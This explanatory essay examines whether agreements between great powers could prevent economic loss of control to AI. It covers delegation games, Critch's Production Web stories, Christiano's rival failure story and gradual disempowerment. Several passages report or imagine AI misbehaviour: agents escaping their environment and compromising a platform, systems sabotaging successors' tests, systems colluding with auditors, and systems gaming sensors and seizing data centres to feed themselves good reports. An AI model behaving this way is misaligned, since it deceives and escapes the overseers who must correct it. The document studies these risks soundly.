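# Economic Loss of Control to AI Despite Agreements Between Great Powers

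## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Economic loss of control to AI would occur if people could no longer steer an economy because companies had handed their decisions to AI systems. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying its owner. The better-known danger is a race between the United States and China to build the most capable AI, and the obvious remedy is a deal between the two governments. Some writers on AI safety argue that such a deal, even if both sides kept it, would leave the economic danger in place, because companies would still compete for customers and each would still gain by letting AI decide more. These writers fear a multipolar failure, which is a catastrophe caused by many competing actors and systems together rather than by any single one.

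### Three contests

People use "AI race" to mean several rivalries. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) counts two, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and finds no meaningful regulation of either. The economic argument depends on a third rivalry, between ordinary companies.

States compete for power, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists three dangers when they race to develop AI: the United States might lose, the race might push states to automate nuclear decisions and unsettle the balance of power, and humanity might lose control of AI altogether. A government in this race worries about what its rival can do, so it may change its behaviour if it can verify its rival's promises.

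AI developers are competing for the best model, though some of their own people want to slow down. According to *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The month before, OpenAI agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work. Developers are also handing over their own research to AI systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that there is a significant chance they will eventually entrust part of it to a system that does not share their aims, and that this system could then sabotage the tests of its successors.

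Ordinary companies compete for customers. Most banks, retailers and hauliers don't train frontier models; they buy AI from companies that do. A retailer whose AI sets better prices can take customers from a slower rival even if nobody trains a stronger model next year.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) treats rivalry between firms and rivalry in AI development as separate games. Dasdan argues that both meet the same five conditions for a coordination failure: many independent actors, choices that harm others, a higher payoff for whoever defects, a joint result worse than mutual restraint, and serious obstacles to enforcement. They are still separate games because the players differ, and so would the parties to any settlement. Dasdan's formal model of firms is also about working hours, so it supports the general form of the economic argument but has little bearing on handing decisions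 to AI.

### Racing agreements and deployment rules

A racing agreement is an agreement between states that limits or slows the development of the most capable AI. It might cap the computing power used to train a model, or forbid developers from automating AI research. A deployment rule governs how companies and government bodies may use existing AI. It might require a person to review every loan refusal, or tax decisions that nobody reviews.

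The line between them can blur. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, recounts how the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. The company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it pointed out that the vulnerability could already be reproduced in rival systems. The order was directed at a developer, but it took existing AI away from users. The analysis concludes that governments should shift from stopping AI to controlling its most dangerous uses. It also raises a fair objection to this advice, which is that if nobody can verify a limit on capability, there is little reason to expect any other restraint to hold.

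Coordination is also harder when more parties are involved. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz regards stopping deployment as a far harder coordination problem than pausing development, because nations, companies and individuals all compete over deployment. Only a few developers train frontier models, while almost any business can use one. Even a pause in development is far from being achieved. In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI, which the US–China dialogue would presumably have to produce.

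### Delegation and human direction

Delegation means giving an AI system the authority to decide or act without a person approving each step. For example, a purchasing manager delegates by letting a system place orders up to a budget, but not by reading and signing each order it drafts. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a manager who signs an order every four seconds is not meaningfully reviewing them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or that people have little incentive to oversee.

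Human direction is the ability of people to notice where an economy or institution is heading and to change its course. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, offer a more exact account of what this involves. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, leaving out goals that would come about anyway (nobody controls the sunrise). An entity in control needs four things:

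- the ability to set and revise goals
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening
- enough capacity to counter disturbances
- subordinate parts whose goals do not work against each other

Noticing where an economy is heading is a matter of sensing. Changing its course takes intervention, and often a revision of goals as well.

Control in this sense depends on who holds it and at what level, and several parties can lose it at once. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with the Titanic. The captain lost command of the ship and then his life, and the company failed to carry its passengers safely to New York. Some survivors lost their belongings and arrived later than planned, but they still reached America, which was the goal they cared about most. Losses in an automated economy could be just as uneven. Shareholders might keep receiving the profits they wanted while a government lost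 any way to find out how companies reached their decisions.

People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Two booksellers on Amazon once used repricing programs that reacted to each other and raised the price of one book above $23 million, too high for it to sell. Neither program had malfunctioned. The damage was trivial because either seller could have entered a new price, but the example shows that systems that obey their owners can produce a result no owner chose. Chin and colleagues leave game-theoretic situations to further work, so their framework describes what control people could lose but does not show that competition will cause the loss.

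### The argument in steps

The economic argument runs as follows.

1. Companies gain by delegating decisions to AI, because the decisions come faster and cost less.
2. Companies that refuse lose ground to those that delegate, so delegation spreads even among the reluctant.
3. Automated companies come to depend on one another for supplies, payments and contracts, at a speed people cannot match. Going back alone becomes very costly.
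4. People can no longer steer the whole, although each system may still obey its owner.
5. A racing agreement limits which AI developers may build and changes none of these incentives. The loss can therefore happen under an agreement that every state keeps.

The most widely shared of these ideas is that rivalry forces delegation. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) predicted that people would let AIs make important decisions with very little oversight, as they got used to AIs and as companies had to do so to stay in the market. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes participants who cede control because they would fall behind if they didn't, such as a chief executive whose competitors have AI aides that decide faster and better. The *International AI Safety Report* makes a weaker claim, that competitive pressure can lead companies or governments to delegate more than they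 would otherwise choose. These predictions are about incentives, so they could be right that delegation will increase but badly wrong about how fast.

There is less evidence for dependence. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) proposes that managers hand AI the decisions they disagree about most, such as how to weigh safety against speed, because a system that rules out some options spares them the negotiation. With less practice, the organisation may lose its ability to settle such conflicts, which would make leaving the vendor harder. This is a conjecture about one customer and one supplier, but the argument requires a web of companies that rely on each other's automated systems. Its main source for such a web is the Production Web, a set of stories that Andrew Critch (2021) invented to illustrate the danger in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

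The most contested step is the claim that humans could lose control even if every AI does exactly what its operators tell it, a process known as gradual disempowerment. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a former team lead at Anthropic, argued for this claim in an interview with Robert Wiblin. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes it. It argues that the paths to disempowerment that involve no power-seeking AI still rely on misaligned AI, and that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good for people and even increase their effective control. The objection seems strong for a single company, whose owner may see more and act sooner with a faithful and capable adviser. It is weaker for the economy as a whole, because even if each AI serves its owner faithfully, there is no guarantee that anyone can see or correct the combined result. Much depends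 on whether people also use AI to monitor and adjust that result, and on whether they have the authority to do so.

Critch and Mowshowitz come closest to stating the conclusion about agreements outright. Critch argues that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company will not be enough to stop the process, and in one version of his Production Web scenario, countries with strict rules loosen them or fall behind. Extending his argument from companies to treaties is a short further step. Mowshowitz treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline even if developers solve alignment, and distinguishes halting deployment from the easier task of pausing development. Duvenaud, Dasdan, and Chin and colleagues supply premises, but someone could accept everything they say and still hold that a good enough agreement on racing would remove the danger.

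### An invented example with two companies

A simple game with invented companies and figures shows when that would be true. Two wholesalers, Arden and Brook, sell the same goods in different countries and compete for the same customers. Each can let an AI system set prices and place orders, or keep requiring a manager to approve each decision. The table gives their yearly earnings in millions, with Arden's first.

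| | Brook keeps approval | Brook delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Arden keeps approval | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| Arden delegates | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

If Brook keeps approval, Arden earns 70 by delegating and 50 by keeping approval. If Brook delegates, Arden earns 40 by delegating and 20 by keeping approval. Arden earns more by delegating in either case, so delegation is its dominant strategy. Brook faces the same payoffs, so it also delegates. Each earns 40, although each would have earned 50 if both had kept approval.

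Now suppose their governments sign a racing agreement that forbids any model stronger than today's. Arden and Brook already have the system they need, so no entry in the table changes and both still delegate. The agreement might keep the problem from growing, since a stronger model could have raised the lone delegator's earnings from 70 to 90 and strengthened the incentive to delegate.

A deployment rule can change the companies' incentives. If both governments fine any company 25 for delegating, a company that is caught earns 45 when it delegates alone, compared with 50 for approval, and 15 when its rival also delegates, compared with 20. Approval is then the better choice whatever the rival does, as long as detection is likely enough. Delegation brings an extra 20 before any fine, so the expected fine has to exceed 20. That requires a chance of detection above 80% with a fine of 25, or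 above 40% with a fine of 50. In both cases, inspectors have to be able to tell real approval from a manager signing without reading.

If Arden's country alone imposes the fine, Brook still delegates. Arden would earn 15 after the fine if it also delegated and 20 if it held back, so it holds back and Brook earns 70. Arden's government has preserved human approval at home, but its fine has shifted the market to a foreign company that operates without human approval.

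Governments that care only about their own company's earnings then face the same choice as the companies did. If both impose the fine, their companies earn 50 each. If only one does, its company earns 20 and the other earns 70. If neither does, both earn 40. Each government therefore does better by dropping the fine, whatever the other does, even though both companies would earn more if both governments kept it. This is regulatory competition, in which states loosen their rules to attract or keep business that could move elsewhere. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar scenario in which leaders sign several agreements to limit automation, but any nation that cheats captures global market share, and the economies of countries that comply shrink. A scenario is not evidence, but the payoffs show why a deployment rule may need an international agreement too, with different terms from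 a ban on stronger models.

The table counts only what the companies earn and leaves out human direction. If mutual delegation earned each company 60 instead of 40, both would still delegate, and neither would have reason to regret it or ask for a rule. Any loss to the public would be the same. The argument therefore does not depend on the companies' own losses, though they make the trap easier to see.

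There is an exception that matters for treaty design. If an agreement comes early enough, or sets its limit low enough, AI remains too weak for delegation to be profitable, because an unsupervised system makes costly mistakes and customers move to the more careful company. Suppose a company then earns 50 by keeping human approval and 45 by delegating when its rival keeps approval, and 55 by keeping approval and 40 by delegating when its rival delegates. Both companies keep their managers without any fine or inspector, so the racing agreement has removed the trap. *Keep the Future Human* proposes closing the gates to artificial general intelligence, which would limit capability itself and could work this way if the gates closed in time.

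*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) derives a similar trap from costs and revenues. Each of N identical firms chooses what share of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the firm s, but the displaced worker spends less, which reduces demand across the sector by ℓ. The firm bears only its own portion of that loss, ℓ/N. If the cost of fitting AI into the business rises at rate k as the firm automates more, each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k, up to all of its tasks, whatever its rivals do. Firms maximising their joint profit would count the whole loss and automate only (s − ℓ)/k. Suppose AI does a task for 30% of the wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income in the sector. In a market with very many firms, each then automates twice the share that would maximise joint profit. In this model, non-binding pacts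 fail to correct the excess, but a tax on each automated task does.

The harm in the paper's model is lost consumer demand, not lost human direction, so the paper supplies only a premise. It does support the exception, since no firm automates when the saving s is no greater than ℓ/N. But the exception could be narrow, because in a market with many firms ℓ/N is close to zero and almost any saving is enough to start automation. An agreement that relied on keeping AI weak to protect such a market would need a very low limit on AI capability.

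Restraint can hold under other assumptions. Suppose Arden and Brook face the same choice every year, and each responds to the other's delegating by delegating permanently. A company that delegates first then gains 20 once and loses 10 in every later year. Restraint can hold if each company values next year's earnings at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Dasdan notes that such cooperation requires patient players, endless repetition and perfectly observable actions, and argues that real competition between firms does not meet those conditions.

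Customers might also slow AI's economic gains by refusing to buy from it. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) models two people and an AI agent who buy services from one another. The first person gets 100 from a purchase from the AI and 5 from a purchase from the other person. In one equilibrium both people still refuse to buy from the AI, because it spends its income on itself, while money they pay each other comes back to them. The first person needs twenty purchases worth 5 each to match the 100, even before discounting for delay, so this equilibrium requires very patient buyers.

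The payoffs in all these games are assumptions. We would need evidence to know whether a real company that keeps its managers falls to 20 while its rival climbs to 70, or is hardly affected.

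## The Production Web stories of 2021

A game between two companies leaves out their suppliers, their banks and most of the governments that might step in. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, included these in a set of short stories in 2021. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, companies automate their management, trade more and more with one another, and finally use up things that people need to stay alive. Critch calls this network the Production Web. He tells the story in four versions and adds a separate one about an accidental war. The stories are fiction, so they are not evidence of how likely such a catastrophe is. But governments act differently from one version to the next, which makes the stories useful for finding steps that an agreement between states could block.

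### From management software to extinction

Version 1a begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into management assistants, which analyse a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can run their staff directly and even handle conflicts between colleagues. It spreads to nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives. Firms that keep people in charge fall behind, so every firm faces pressure to automate.

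Automated firms then start to form an economy of their own. In *TASRA*, a later paper that retells the story, Critch and Russell (2023) explain that this happens because a company that wants to close deals quickly will prefer partners that are also fully automated. The web comes to include companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. One company develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

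An ordinary company has to please people, because people are its customers or its customers' customers. In the Production Web, a mine can sell to a factory, which sells machines to a builder, which builds the next mine. The companies can be each other's customers and need nothing from outside the web. Critch and Russell call this closing the loop, and conclude that companies inside it have no commercial incentive to protect human well-being. They compare the web to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and material from the sea and sometimes poisons swimmers as a side effect.

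For a long time people have little reason to object, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Antitrust policy judges companies by consumer welfare, so it is also hard to bring a case against them. Banks run by people are too slow for the web, so its members switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even the boards cannot tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that something is wrong, the facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle until nobody can survive.

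Nearly all the versions assume that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who considers Critch's post one of the most important on AI risk, still doubted this assumption. Real companies can stay inefficient for years if they are big enough, and customers can push back. These frictions might not change the ending, but they would give governments more time to notice where things were heading.

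### The process behind the versions

In version 1b, coding assistants arrive before management assistants and engineers lose their jobs before managers do, but the story ends the same way. Critch explains this by saying that both versions contain a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), which tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic because the people in front may swap places with the people behind. If you want to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it can be easier to talk the whole group into going somewhere else.

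Critch thinks of the competitive pressure to produce in the Production Web as a control loop, like a thermostat that keeps bringing a room back to the same temperature. Slower producers lose business to faster ones, and because people are slow, the loop keeps removing them from production, regardless of whether managers or engineers are removed first.

Critch accepts two descriptions of the resulting disaster, and each suggests a remedy. In the first, many agents contributed and none was chiefly responsible, so developers should give every agent a strong preference against pushing people aside. In the second, competition gradually excluded people, so society should reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. He considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary, but says someone still has to work out what level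 is tolerable in any given industry.

Some processes of this kind could do good. Critch endorses a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for a market in which organisations compete to supply regulation, because the same competitive force might then help rules keep up with technology. He also cites research on safety standards that found that races to the top or the middle have happened before, and that competition is likely to work differently in different industries. This is a substantial concession, because an industry in which competition raises safety standards would not need a treaty to make it safe.

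Critch varies who automates first, but all four versions start with new AI software, and in all of them AI systems go on to develop better AI. An agreement not to race could interrupt every version near its start if it was strict enough to prevent the founding algorithm or to stop AI from building its successors. The stories therefore illustrate a process that continues whoever automates first, but they don't show that it would continue under a cap on capability. If the agreement came after management assistants were on sale, companies would be in the same position as the two wholesalers, and the outcome would depend on how much they could do with the software they already had.

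### Countries that loosen their rules

In version 1c, governments and banks have a better chance of keeping track of the companies. Some banks automate their operations and keep up with the companies' payments, so a record of the transactions remains. Regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend, how the spending serves their business objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society.

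Then some countries loosen their rules to attract Production Web companies. These countries' economies boom, bringing more export revenue and more goods and services for their citizens. Stricter countries either do the same or "fall behind in significance". Later, when some people ask their governments to shut the Production Web down, officials find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

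The governments of the two wholesalers faced the same problem, but now any country can cause it. Even if the United States and China stopped racing and agreed on strict rules for companies, they could still lose business to third countries that loosened theirs. Critch does not say how large these countries are, and the story is much less plausible if they are small.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, made that objection in the comments. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined economy of more than $40 trillion, compared with more than $14 trillion for China and over $130 trillion for the world. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries over matters much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn them about conflict and "unregulated AI havens", and the governments would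 be few enough to bargain with one another and could afford restraint. Shulman allowed that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could block them.

Shulman's case for optimism depends on an agreement that covers the havens, and a deal that only limited the training of new models would not. In effect, he argues that great powers could impose a deployment rule on everyone else if they saw the need.

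Critch doubted that the great powers would see the danger in time. He imagined two rival cultures, A and B, which both want to preserve human values. A group within A adopts more efficient business practices that disregard those values, and the change is subtle enough that the leaders of A and B never meet to regulate it. A becomes more productive and begins to threaten B, whose leaders let a similar group grow in B. These small advantages add up over time. Critch gave a 10% or greater chance that such a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would cause human extinction this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single system. Shulman thought the United States and China might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but probably wouldn't.

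Neither of them had evidence that could settle this, and much of it depends on whether governments get warning. A government that can see people losing control has strong reason to act, but it cannot act on a change that looks like ordinary growth. The rivals in Critch's story also copy each other partly out of geopolitical fear. An agreement that made A and B less afraid of each other could weaken that motive, even if it had no clauses about business.

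### Disarmament and flash wars

Events move much faster in version 1d. A company releases free software for building decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which in this story are programs that search the web for profitable deals, broker them by email and take a cut in a new digital currency. Dozens of DAOs exist by day 60. They buy computing power and start their own AI research. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, and they then build free solar-powered homes and robotic farms. Some homeowners, whose property is losing value, receive cars and yachts to discourage them from demanding regulation. News sites secretly run by DAOs keep the public enthusiastic.

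At the start of the second year, a DAO brokers a deal with every nuclear-armed state to eliminate nuclear weapons, and the public celebrates. Meanwhile, three DAOs have begun covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and they divide the planet among themselves to avoid fighting. People realise too late what is happening and die out, as in the other versions.

The catastrophe in version 1d does not require a war between states, and ending the nuclear threat does nothing to prevent it. But the story is a weak test of an agreement to limit an AI race, because the deal covers warheads, not AI, and by the time it is signed, DAOs already run much of the economy and their own research. Some of the leaders also agree under threat from lethal drones. A treaty on AI itself, negotiated early by two governments, would be very different.

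A treaty could do far more about what Critch calls a flash war. Two countries each build AI to monitor the other's weapons and deter an attack. In one variant, each connects its system to automatic, all-out retaliation. In the other, people watch the screens under public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack. Either way, one country's system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone.

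Critch says the underlying process is the deterrence of major threats with major threats. More reliable detectors would reduce the danger, as would more trust between the two countries and a way to de-escalate. The governments control the weapons and the orders to use them, so they could remove the cause by agreeing to give up immediate all-out retaliation, or to check every alarm with each other before retaliating. A promise to keep people in the loop would be less useful than it sounds, because people are in the loop in one variant, and it ends just as badly.

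In the Production Web, thousands of companies make the dangerous decisions, so there is no equivalent pair of signatories. Governments would have to gain control over those decisions before they could trade them away in a treaty.

One reader proposed a flash war in which the AI systems sincerely serve their governments but are bad at military bargaining, so they make hair-trigger commitments and persuade their leaders that this is the best strategy. Shulman replied that an AI system powerful enough to have such authority should not be terrible at forecasting the risk. The reader was less sure, because leaders might see a system do well in many fields and wrongly assume it was competent in this one.

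### Whether the companies' AI is aligned

Critch's text suggests that the companies' AI in the Production Web is not aligned with their owners, so the story may not illustrate a loss of control among obedient systems. Critch writes that the companies could loosely be described as maximising production, but that their true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" which developers tuned for productive business practices when management assistants were new. Owners also want other things, usually including money they can spend and a habitable planet.

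Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pressed the point in the comments. He argued that an aligned company would also be fully automated, join the network of trade and produce at close to maximum efficiency, and he asked where it would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. Competition might force companies to produce and invest a great deal, but it would not determine what happened to the proceeds. If oxygen ran short, an aligned system that could still secure electricity for factories should put the same effort into securing air for its owners. An aligned chief executive should also tell the board that the whole economy was heading for disaster, since nobody in it would be getting what they wanted.

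Christiano also thought that caring about people would be only a small competitive disadvantage. He estimated that if savers on average reinvest 99% of their income, someone who reinvests only 95% would lose about half their share of the world's wealth while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the loss is closer to a third, which makes the disadvantage even smaller. Taxes and wars redistribute wealth much faster than either figure implies.

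Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, and he considered it unsafe to treat an almost perfectly aligned system as perfectly aligned. He then described how a company might drift. At first an automated chief executive meets the board regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. Even if it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch cited antitrust law as one obstacle.

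Christiano answered that such a system is plainly misaligned. To him, a system that keeps people happy with each decision while drifting away from what they want is a central example of what alignment research should prevent. Critch had already agreed to call the companies in his story misaligned, though he preferred "imperfectly aligned". He maintained that each part of the web satisfied the people dealing with it well enough for them to let it continue, and that the failure lay in the web as a whole.

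The story about the boards is a better argument than the one in the original post because it shows how competition gives owners a reason to give up some control. But it still depends on the system doing worse when nobody checks it. If a faithful system would have made the same decisions without the meetings, cancelling them would do no harm. So even with Critch's additions, the Production Web stories describe companies that accept less alignment because their rivals do, and do not clearly describe a failure among aligned systems.

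One reader suspected that the two men had different ideas of how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can complete one in a couple of days, the system was already nearly aligned, and competition is to blame for the decision to skip it. If a check-in takes a large share of the effort that went into training, the system was badly misaligned to begin with. In the first case, a law requiring every company to hold check-ins could fix the problem, because it would slow them all equally. Companies might even welcome such a deployment rule.

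Critch had suggested that the parts of American and Chinese culture devoted to production would cooperate so well that they would overwhelm both cultures. Christiano also asked why, if both countries made widgets, American widget makers would share what they knew with Chinese ones. He argued that a firm that gave its insights away would lose out to firms that sold them, and that selling them also served the United States. Critch answered that automated companies might negotiate so quickly and inventively that they would reach deals people could not, such as charging each other lower prices when both gained. This explains how companies might get better at bargaining, but not why the gains would fail to reach the companies' owners.

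### Christiano's own failure story

Christiano published a rival account, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), the following month. Much of the economy in it looks the same. AI runs factories, warehouses and construction, chooses investments and designs better AI. People can no longer understand why a factory is laid out as it is, so they judge the systems by results, such as whether shareholders get paid and whether cities survive in war games.

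The early failures are minor and people can correct them. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to produce a great quarterly report. Developers respond by training the systems with penalties for anything that later turns out to be fraudulent, and by adding more cameras and sensors, and audits of the auditors. This works for a long time. But each system is learning to make sure that nothing looks wrong, even when something is. As machines come to build and maintain the sensors too, people lose any independent way to check. Eventually the systems seize the data centres and feed themselves good reports forever, and people end up dead or powerless.

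Christiano stated explicitly that every individual machine in this story is misaligned, rather than trying to help people and failing because of how it interacts with the others. The story also assumes that alignment is harder, and society more competent, than he expected, and he thought these assumptions less likely than not.

States play a larger part here than in most versions of the Production Web. American defence officials want the boom to go as fast at home as in China, because falling even a few years behind could make the country irrelevant. At one stage, people are frightened but still understand the economy well enough to switch the new factories off. No country dares to do it alone, and the Americans' own AI systems can show them forecasts of what would happen if they stopped and China didn't. An agreement between the two governments could allow both to stop at this point. It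 would have to be much broader than most proposals to stop a race, covering factories, drones and automated finance as well as the training of new models.

Later in the story, states sign treaties to prevent some of the worst abuses. People can tell that the treaties work to some extent, because nobody is dying, but they cannot tell what the treaties do. Scholars study them like a complex biological system, with little hope of understanding them. The parties might all be complying, but no person could confirm it. An agreement in such a world would need verification that people could understand without relying on the systems the agreement was supposed to restrain.

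### Coordination or alignment

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised both stories for his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought they described much the same failure. Critch presented it mainly as a failure of coordination and Christiano as a failure of alignment. Shah thought that both failures made the stories more plausible, and that fixing or greatly reducing either one would make the stories no longer seem very plausible. Critch agreed. Shah guessed that a technical researcher's extra hour was better spent on alignment, though he thought it mattered more which subject the researcher found more interesting.

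If Shah is right, coordination alone could be enough, but he meant coordination in general. An agreement not to race coordinates a few developers and their governments. The boards that cancel their check-ins in Critch's story would not be parties to it. The agreement could still help indirectly, by giving researchers time to solve alignment before companies hand over more decisions.

*Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* (2026), an essay for Imagining the Digital Future, reads the stories in this second way. It cites Critch's post as an analysis of how humanity could go extinct, then argues that survival probably depends on international cooperation to restrict AI that can outthink people until alignment catches up. This makes sense on Christiano's view of the Production Web, because he believed that aligning each system with its user would be enough to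 avoid that outcome. On Critch's view, people would also have to use the extra time to develop a way for companies to bargain with each other.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher on AI risk, agreed that Critch's post showed that some important problems do not involve agency. But he believed the biggest problems did involve agency, meaning AI systems with aims of their own, and he called the post a distraction from them. If he is right, a treaty that stopped developers from building such systems would remove most of the danger, leaving a comparatively small economic risk.

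### What Critch has changed

In the 2023 retelling, which Critch wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the companies instead pursue a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which their software has learned by imitating human business leaders. This partly answers Christiano's question about where such goals would come from. Executives sometimes chase growth or prestige at their shareholders' expense, and a system that copied them closely would do the same. But it would be copying what executives did in the past, which isn't the same as doing what the owners want.

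*TASRA* also changes the ending, so that humanity faces a collective action problem over when and how to physically stop the web. At best, people manage a shutdown and suffer decades of economic dislocation, possibly with famine. At worst, they fight the companies or die before they can defend themselves. Critch and Russell conclude that effective regulatory foresight and coordination are key, and they point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which classifies and tests products whose harms no single consumer could detect. They noted that the United States had no comparable body for algorithms.

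In October 2024, Critch's *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* renamed the danger "industrial dehumanization", meaning the gradual automation of industries until they can sustain an economy without people. He also gave it a much higher probability than before. He estimated a 35% chance that humanity would go extinct after losing control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, and a further 50% chance that it would go extinct later through industrial dehumanization, with the last people most likely dying between 2040 and 2050. He clarified in the comments that he had counted these as separate outcomes, for a total of 85%.

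Critch's estimates suggest that an agreement that addressed just the first danger would reduce the total risk only slightly. Critch thinks the main thing that could reduce the 35% is government regulation that firmly prohibits uncontrolled intelligence explosions, in which AI research and development becomes fully automated. An international ban of that kind would be a racing agreement. Critch gives humanity a 65% chance of surviving the first AGI systems, but a 50% chance of surviving them and then succumbing to industrial dehumanization, which is about 77% of the cases where it survives them. If the ban worked perfectly and the same odds applied to the cases where it saved humanity, the total risk would fall only from 85% to 77%. The figures are one person's very rough judgement, and a ban might well lower the later risk too by buying time.

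Critch also changed his view of who is to blame. In 2021 he stressed boards and cultures that all wished the others would slow down, but in 2024 he stressed successionism, his word for accepting that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. He expected 1–10% of people to willingly tolerate this and to gain power as the economy automated, until AI replaced them too. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he guessed that more than 1% of AI developers, perhaps as many as 10%, already felt that way. This is weak evidence even about developers, because the people who talk to Critch about extinction are not a random sample.

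The change matters for alignment because the AI systems in this account may be perfectly obedient to users who do not care whether humanity survives, so making the systems more obedient would not help. Critch had already written in 2021 that the group within culture A was "misaligned with preserving the existence of humanity" but that its technology was aligned with the group. In another post from 2024, *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, he argued that no field of technical research, including alignment, is certain to help humanity regardless of how people apply it. The change gives him a clearer example of catastrophe with aligned systems than the Production Web did, but it does so by making some of the owners dangerous. In the original picture, nobody meant the companies to turn against people.

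In 2021 his remedy was for more researchers to work on bargaining and cooperation between AI systems and the institutions that use them. By 2024 he was running a healthcare company. He hoped industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment, would have a commercial interest in keeping people alive and would lobby for it. But he still thought the world would have to coordinate to protect these industries permanently and to restrain the extreme competition that AGI would cause.

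Readers doubted that this could last. One asked how people could keep the rules in their favour once they had no economic, political or military power to enforce them. Critch replied that he had no model for that, and that people must, almost by definition, keep some of that power to avoid extinction. Another reader pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. On this view, they would lack agreement that extinction was coming and on which policies would prevent it, and AI might help them agree on both.

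## Gradual disempowerment when AI obeys its owners

The Production Web stories left open whether people could lose control of an economy in which every AI system served its owner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that they could. According to the paper, companies and governments treat people reasonably well because they need them. That reason would weaken if AI could take people's place, even if no AI system disobeyed anyone or sought power.

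### Why institutions serve people

The argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these institutions cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
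4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to others, for example when a rich industry uses its money to obtain favourable laws.
6. If the institutions drift far enough together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

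The authors apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as to AI, meaning how far either one gives people what they want.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Anyone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas work to supply it, mostly for their own benefit. The customer can pay because she does useful work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and on the income side, labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century.

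People sometimes influence the economy deliberately, by striking or boycotting a company, but far more often they do it just by going to work and buying what they like. If AI did most of the work, strikes would put little pressure on companies. Wages would also shrink, so people would have less influence as customers unless they got money some other way.

The figures show how heavily the economy relies on people, but they can't establish that this reliance is why the economy serves them, because every economy observed so far has needed people.

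Duvenaud illustrated the fourth claim with clickbait in his interview with Wiblin, recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025. Many people who watch clickbait regret it, and many who make it would prefer to make something better, but better videos get fewer views. Giving every video maker a faithful AI system would not change what the market rewards.

### Four pressures to replace people

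Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the harder ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do both kinds of work, and they describe four pressures on companies to let it.

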